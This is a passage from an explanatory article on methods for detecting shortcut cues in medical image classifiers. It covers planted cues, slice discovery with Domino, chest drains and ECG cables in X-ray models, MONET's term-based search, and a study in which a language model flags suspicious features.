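| Skin lesions | Plasters, rulers, skin markings | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, on 20% of melanomas |
| Views inside the gut | Insertion tubes | Printed time on 10% of diseased images |
| Chest X-rays | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |

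The networks did use the planted cues. Adding the black circle to every skin image in the test set cut one network's accuracy from 87% to 28% and raised its false-alarm rate for melanoma from 2% to 85%.

Pahde and colleagues report detecting every cue they considered, but no single search found them all. For example, sorting images revealed the brighter X-rays, but sorting the network's internal units did not. Someone who didn't already know the shortcut would have to try several searches and recognise the right group in the results.

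Searching for outliers can also miss shortcuts that are common. The team also planted noise in half of the heart recordings (ECGs) that showed one condition. The affected recordings formed a group, but it didn't stand out as unusual, because the network now normally relied on the noise. A search for outliers could miss chest drains for the same reason, since in some collections most patients with a collapsed lung have one. To address this, the team described all of a network's main ways of reaching an answer, including the ordinary ones.

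*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had already extended SpRAy with a score that ranks classes and groups by how clearly they separate, so that a person can check the most suspicious first. But an unusual group may reflect a rare and valid sign of disease. On the skin images, for instance, Pahde and colleagues also found internal units that responded to a bluish tint in melanomas and to red skin around moles. The tint could come from the camera or from the blue-white veil that dermatologists look for. It is unclear whether either colour is a shortcut, because the team tested the effect of adding a cue only for the planted cues. However, DeGrave and colleagues had shown two years earlier that changing the colour of skin photographs alters classifiers' scores.

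Software is more dependable once somebody has recognised a cue in a few images. The team trained a simple classifier to separate images with and without the cue, using the network's internal features *a*(*x*). Its weights *h* then give every other image a score:

*s* = *h* · *a*(*x*)

This score detected pacemakers with an AUC of up to 0.98 in one network, but only 0.70 with features from an early layer. Some of the highest-scoring images labelled as having no pacemaker or ruler did contain one. A person can therefore check the top of a ranked list instead of the whole collection, which would have saved much of the work of labelling chest drains.

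### Grouping images by the model's mistakes

Other programs start with the model's errors. Slice discovery looks for a "slice", a group of similar images on which a model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried an early version in 2019, using clustering on chest drains. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added a step that describes each group in words.

Domino uses a second network, trained on pictures with accompanying text, to turn each image into a list of numbers *z*. Images and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then sorts the images into groups, using *z*, the correct label *y* and the model's answer *ŷ*. An image fits group *j* well if this product is large:

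*P*(*j*) × *P*(*z* | *j*) × *P*(*y* | *j*)^γ × *P*(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ

The researcher chooses γ. A high value produces groups whose images share the same kind of error, such as all false alarms, while a low value produces groups whose images look more alike. To describe a group, Domino averages the numbers that represent its images, subtracts the average for the most common class in the group, and picks the phrase closest to the result from a prepared list. A person must then decide what the groups and their descriptions mean.

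Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they built from everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case they knew which group the model handled badly. Domino identified that group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also suggested phrases to describe the group. For everyday photographs with a misleading correlation, the top phrase was the group's exact name or a synonym 41% of the time.

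A person using Domino to look for an unsuspected shortcut would probably do worse than the evaluation suggests. Domino returns several groups, and the evaluation counted only the one that best matched the known answer. An investigator would have to pick that group without knowing the answer, and the study did not test this with human users.

The results were also least impressive for the cases most like shortcuts. When a misleading correlation caused the errors in everyday photographs, a program that only sorted the images into correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct negatives did better than Domino's grouping method. This makes sense because if a model relies on drains, many of its false alarms will have drains and many of the cases it misses will not. Looking through the model's mistakes, as a radiologist did for the drains, may work as well as more elaborate software for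 finding shortcuts.

### From chest drains to ECG cables

In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), Olesen, Weng and colleagues used slice discovery on two large chest X-ray collections. Their program compressed the features the disease model used to 128 numbers per image. It grouped diseased and healthy patients separately, then ranked the groups by their Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the model's estimated probability of disease and *y* is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one. A confident mistake therefore raises the score more than a hesitant one. The researchers compared the best and worst groups.

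For collapsed lungs, the groups differed in how many patients had drains. The team already had drain labels and cites the earlier discovery as one reason for its hypothesis, so the shortcut it found was already known. According to one sentence in the paper, the worst group of diseased patients had more drains than average and the worst group of healthy patients had fewer, the opposite of what a drain shortcut would produce. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the model was more confident of a collapsed lung in patients with drains, whether or not they had the disease.

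The team did use the drains to offer a new explanation for a known gap between the sexes. Earlier studies had found that models detected a collapsed lung better in one sex than the other, even when the training data had equal numbers of men and women. In the labelled CheXpert images without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so a model that relied on drains would raise more false alarms for men. The difference in AUC between the sexes was significant on an ordinary test set, but not after the team made drains equally common in men and women. The shortcut probably explains much of the gap, although a non-significant result doesn't rule out a remaining difference.

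The team repeated the search for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. Looking at the best and worst groups, they noticed that ECG cables seemed much more common in some than in others. To check, they labelled 100 random images from each of four groups.

| Patients | Group the model handled best | Group the model handled worst |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% had cables | 50% had cables |
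| Without atelectasis | 10% had cables | 95% had cables |

The model did well when cables accompanied the disease and badly when they appeared without it, as it would if it used the cables as a shortcut. Olesen and colleagues call this a previously unknown case. The program helped find it by putting images with and without cables in separate groups, but people looking at those groups identified the cables as the cue.

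The counts don't prove that the model responds to the cables. Patients connected to a heart monitor are often very ill and have their X-rays taken in bed, so the model might instead be using the patient's position or the type of machine. Atelectasis may also look more obvious in such patients. Erasing the cables from real X-rays, or adding them to others, would distinguish these explanations. The researchers weren't medical experts, though cables are fairly easy to recognise.

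### Starting from a list of medical terms

Programs that group images leave a person to work out what the images have in common. *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*, by Kim, Gadgil and their colleagues, presents MONET, which starts from terms that doctors already use. The team came from Stanford and the University of Washington, and Su-In Lee of Washington co-led the project, according to the university's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024). Lee also worked on the audit of COVID-19 models.

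*Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* describes training MONET on 105,550 pairs of skin images and text from medical articles and textbooks. Training gives an image and its own description similar lists of numbers, and makes the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. An investigator can then enter a term such as "ulcer" and score every image by how closely it matches, without labelling any by hand. Comparing average scores between benign and malignant images, or between two hospitals, gives a ranked list of differences. A dermatologist must judge which differences have medical explanations.

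Among the ISIC images that Rieger and colleagues used, for example, a term for coloured plasters should rank high, because only images of benign lesions contained them. Such a ranking wouldn't show that any particular classifier used the plasters. The search also covers only the listed terms, so somebody must have thought to include plasters, even if the investigator didn't suspect them in particular.

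### A language model as the judge

Researchers at the AI company Goodfire had a language model decide which cues were suspicious. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used chest X-rays from CheXpert and a model that detected collapsed lungs. They chose 1,152 training images so that all 576 patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and none of the 576 others did. The detector could therefore match the labels equally well by using the lung or the drain.

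The researchers first ran the X-rays through RAD-DINO, a general-purpose network for chest X-rays, which describes each small patch of an image with 768 numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites such a description as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*z* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*₁₂₂₈₈*d*₁₂₂₈₈

Here *z* is the description of a patch, each *d* is a pattern, called a feature, and at most 64 of the amounts *a* can be nonzero. This limit encourages each feature to correspond to one recognisable thing. The team kept the 120 features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from the others.

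For each feature, the researchers showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training X-rays in which that feature was strongest, with the relevant patches highlighted. The model described the images and gave the feature a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran this step with two sets of instructions, calling each version an agent, and kept the features that scored at least 8.

| | Agent told to look for tubes | Agent told to look for spurious cues |
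|---|---|---|
| What the instructions revealed | Every training patient with a collapsed lung has a drain | Devices, borders, text and positioning can be spurious, with no mention of drains |
| Features kept | 24 | 38 |
| Kept by both agents | 18 | 18 |
| Overlap with the labelled drain direction | 0.982 | 0.983 |

The agent that had not been told about drains described one feature as an "oblique chest drain" and scored it 9 out of 10. It also flagged ECG leads, printed text and the edges of images.

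The overlap in the last row measures how well the kept features recovered the drains. The team used those features to sort 600 X-rays into pairs, in which one X-ray seemed to contain the suspected cues and the other didn't. From the differences within pairs, they calculated eight directions in RAD-DINO's 768 numbers. They also used real drain labels to find the single direction that distinguishes X-rays with drains from those without. An overlap of 1 means this drain direction lies entirely within the space spanned by the eight. Eight random directions would give about √(8/768), or 0.10, so both agents did far better than chance, and naming the drains in advance made almost no difference.

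However, the agents may have contributed less to the overlap than it seems. They never saw drain labels, but the researchers had used those labels to choose the 600 X-rays so that exactly half showed a drain. The presence of a drain was therefore one of the main differences among the images, and seven of the eight directions came from the largest remaining differences within pairs. Even poorly chosen pairs might have captured much of the drain direction. Repeating the calculation with randomly chosen features would show how much the language model contributed, but the paper reports no such comparison.

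Fel and colleagues then retrained the disease model, penalising it for relying on the suspect directions. They tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain, and recorded accuracy in the lowest-scoring group. Ordinary training gave 33.3%, and training on balanced data, in which drains were unrelated to the disease, gave 56.0%. With either agent's directions, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. This is good evidence that the ordinary model had relied on something in those directions. But guessing would average 50% in each group. One patient also changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, so the claim to have beaten balanced training rests on very few patients. The researchers also used drain labels to choose the best settings, which nobody could do for an unsuspected cue.

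The experiment recovered a known shortcut that the researchers had deliberately made perfectly predictive. The second agent is a better test of discovery than the first, but Claude had probably encountered the drain problem in its training data, because it is among the field's most discussed examples. The other cues it flagged were also already known. Zech had pointed out printed text in 2018, and Olesen and colleagues had reported ECG cables for a different lung condition. The team didn't separately test whether the disease model used any of these other cues. A planted cue that appears nowhere in the medical literature would be a stricter test.

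A language model that examines highlighted patches also misses much the same things as a person. Stojnić and colleagues found that photographs of football on the web tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. If a program grouped pictures by traces of the lens, a person or language model examining the group would see a lot of football and might never consider the camera.
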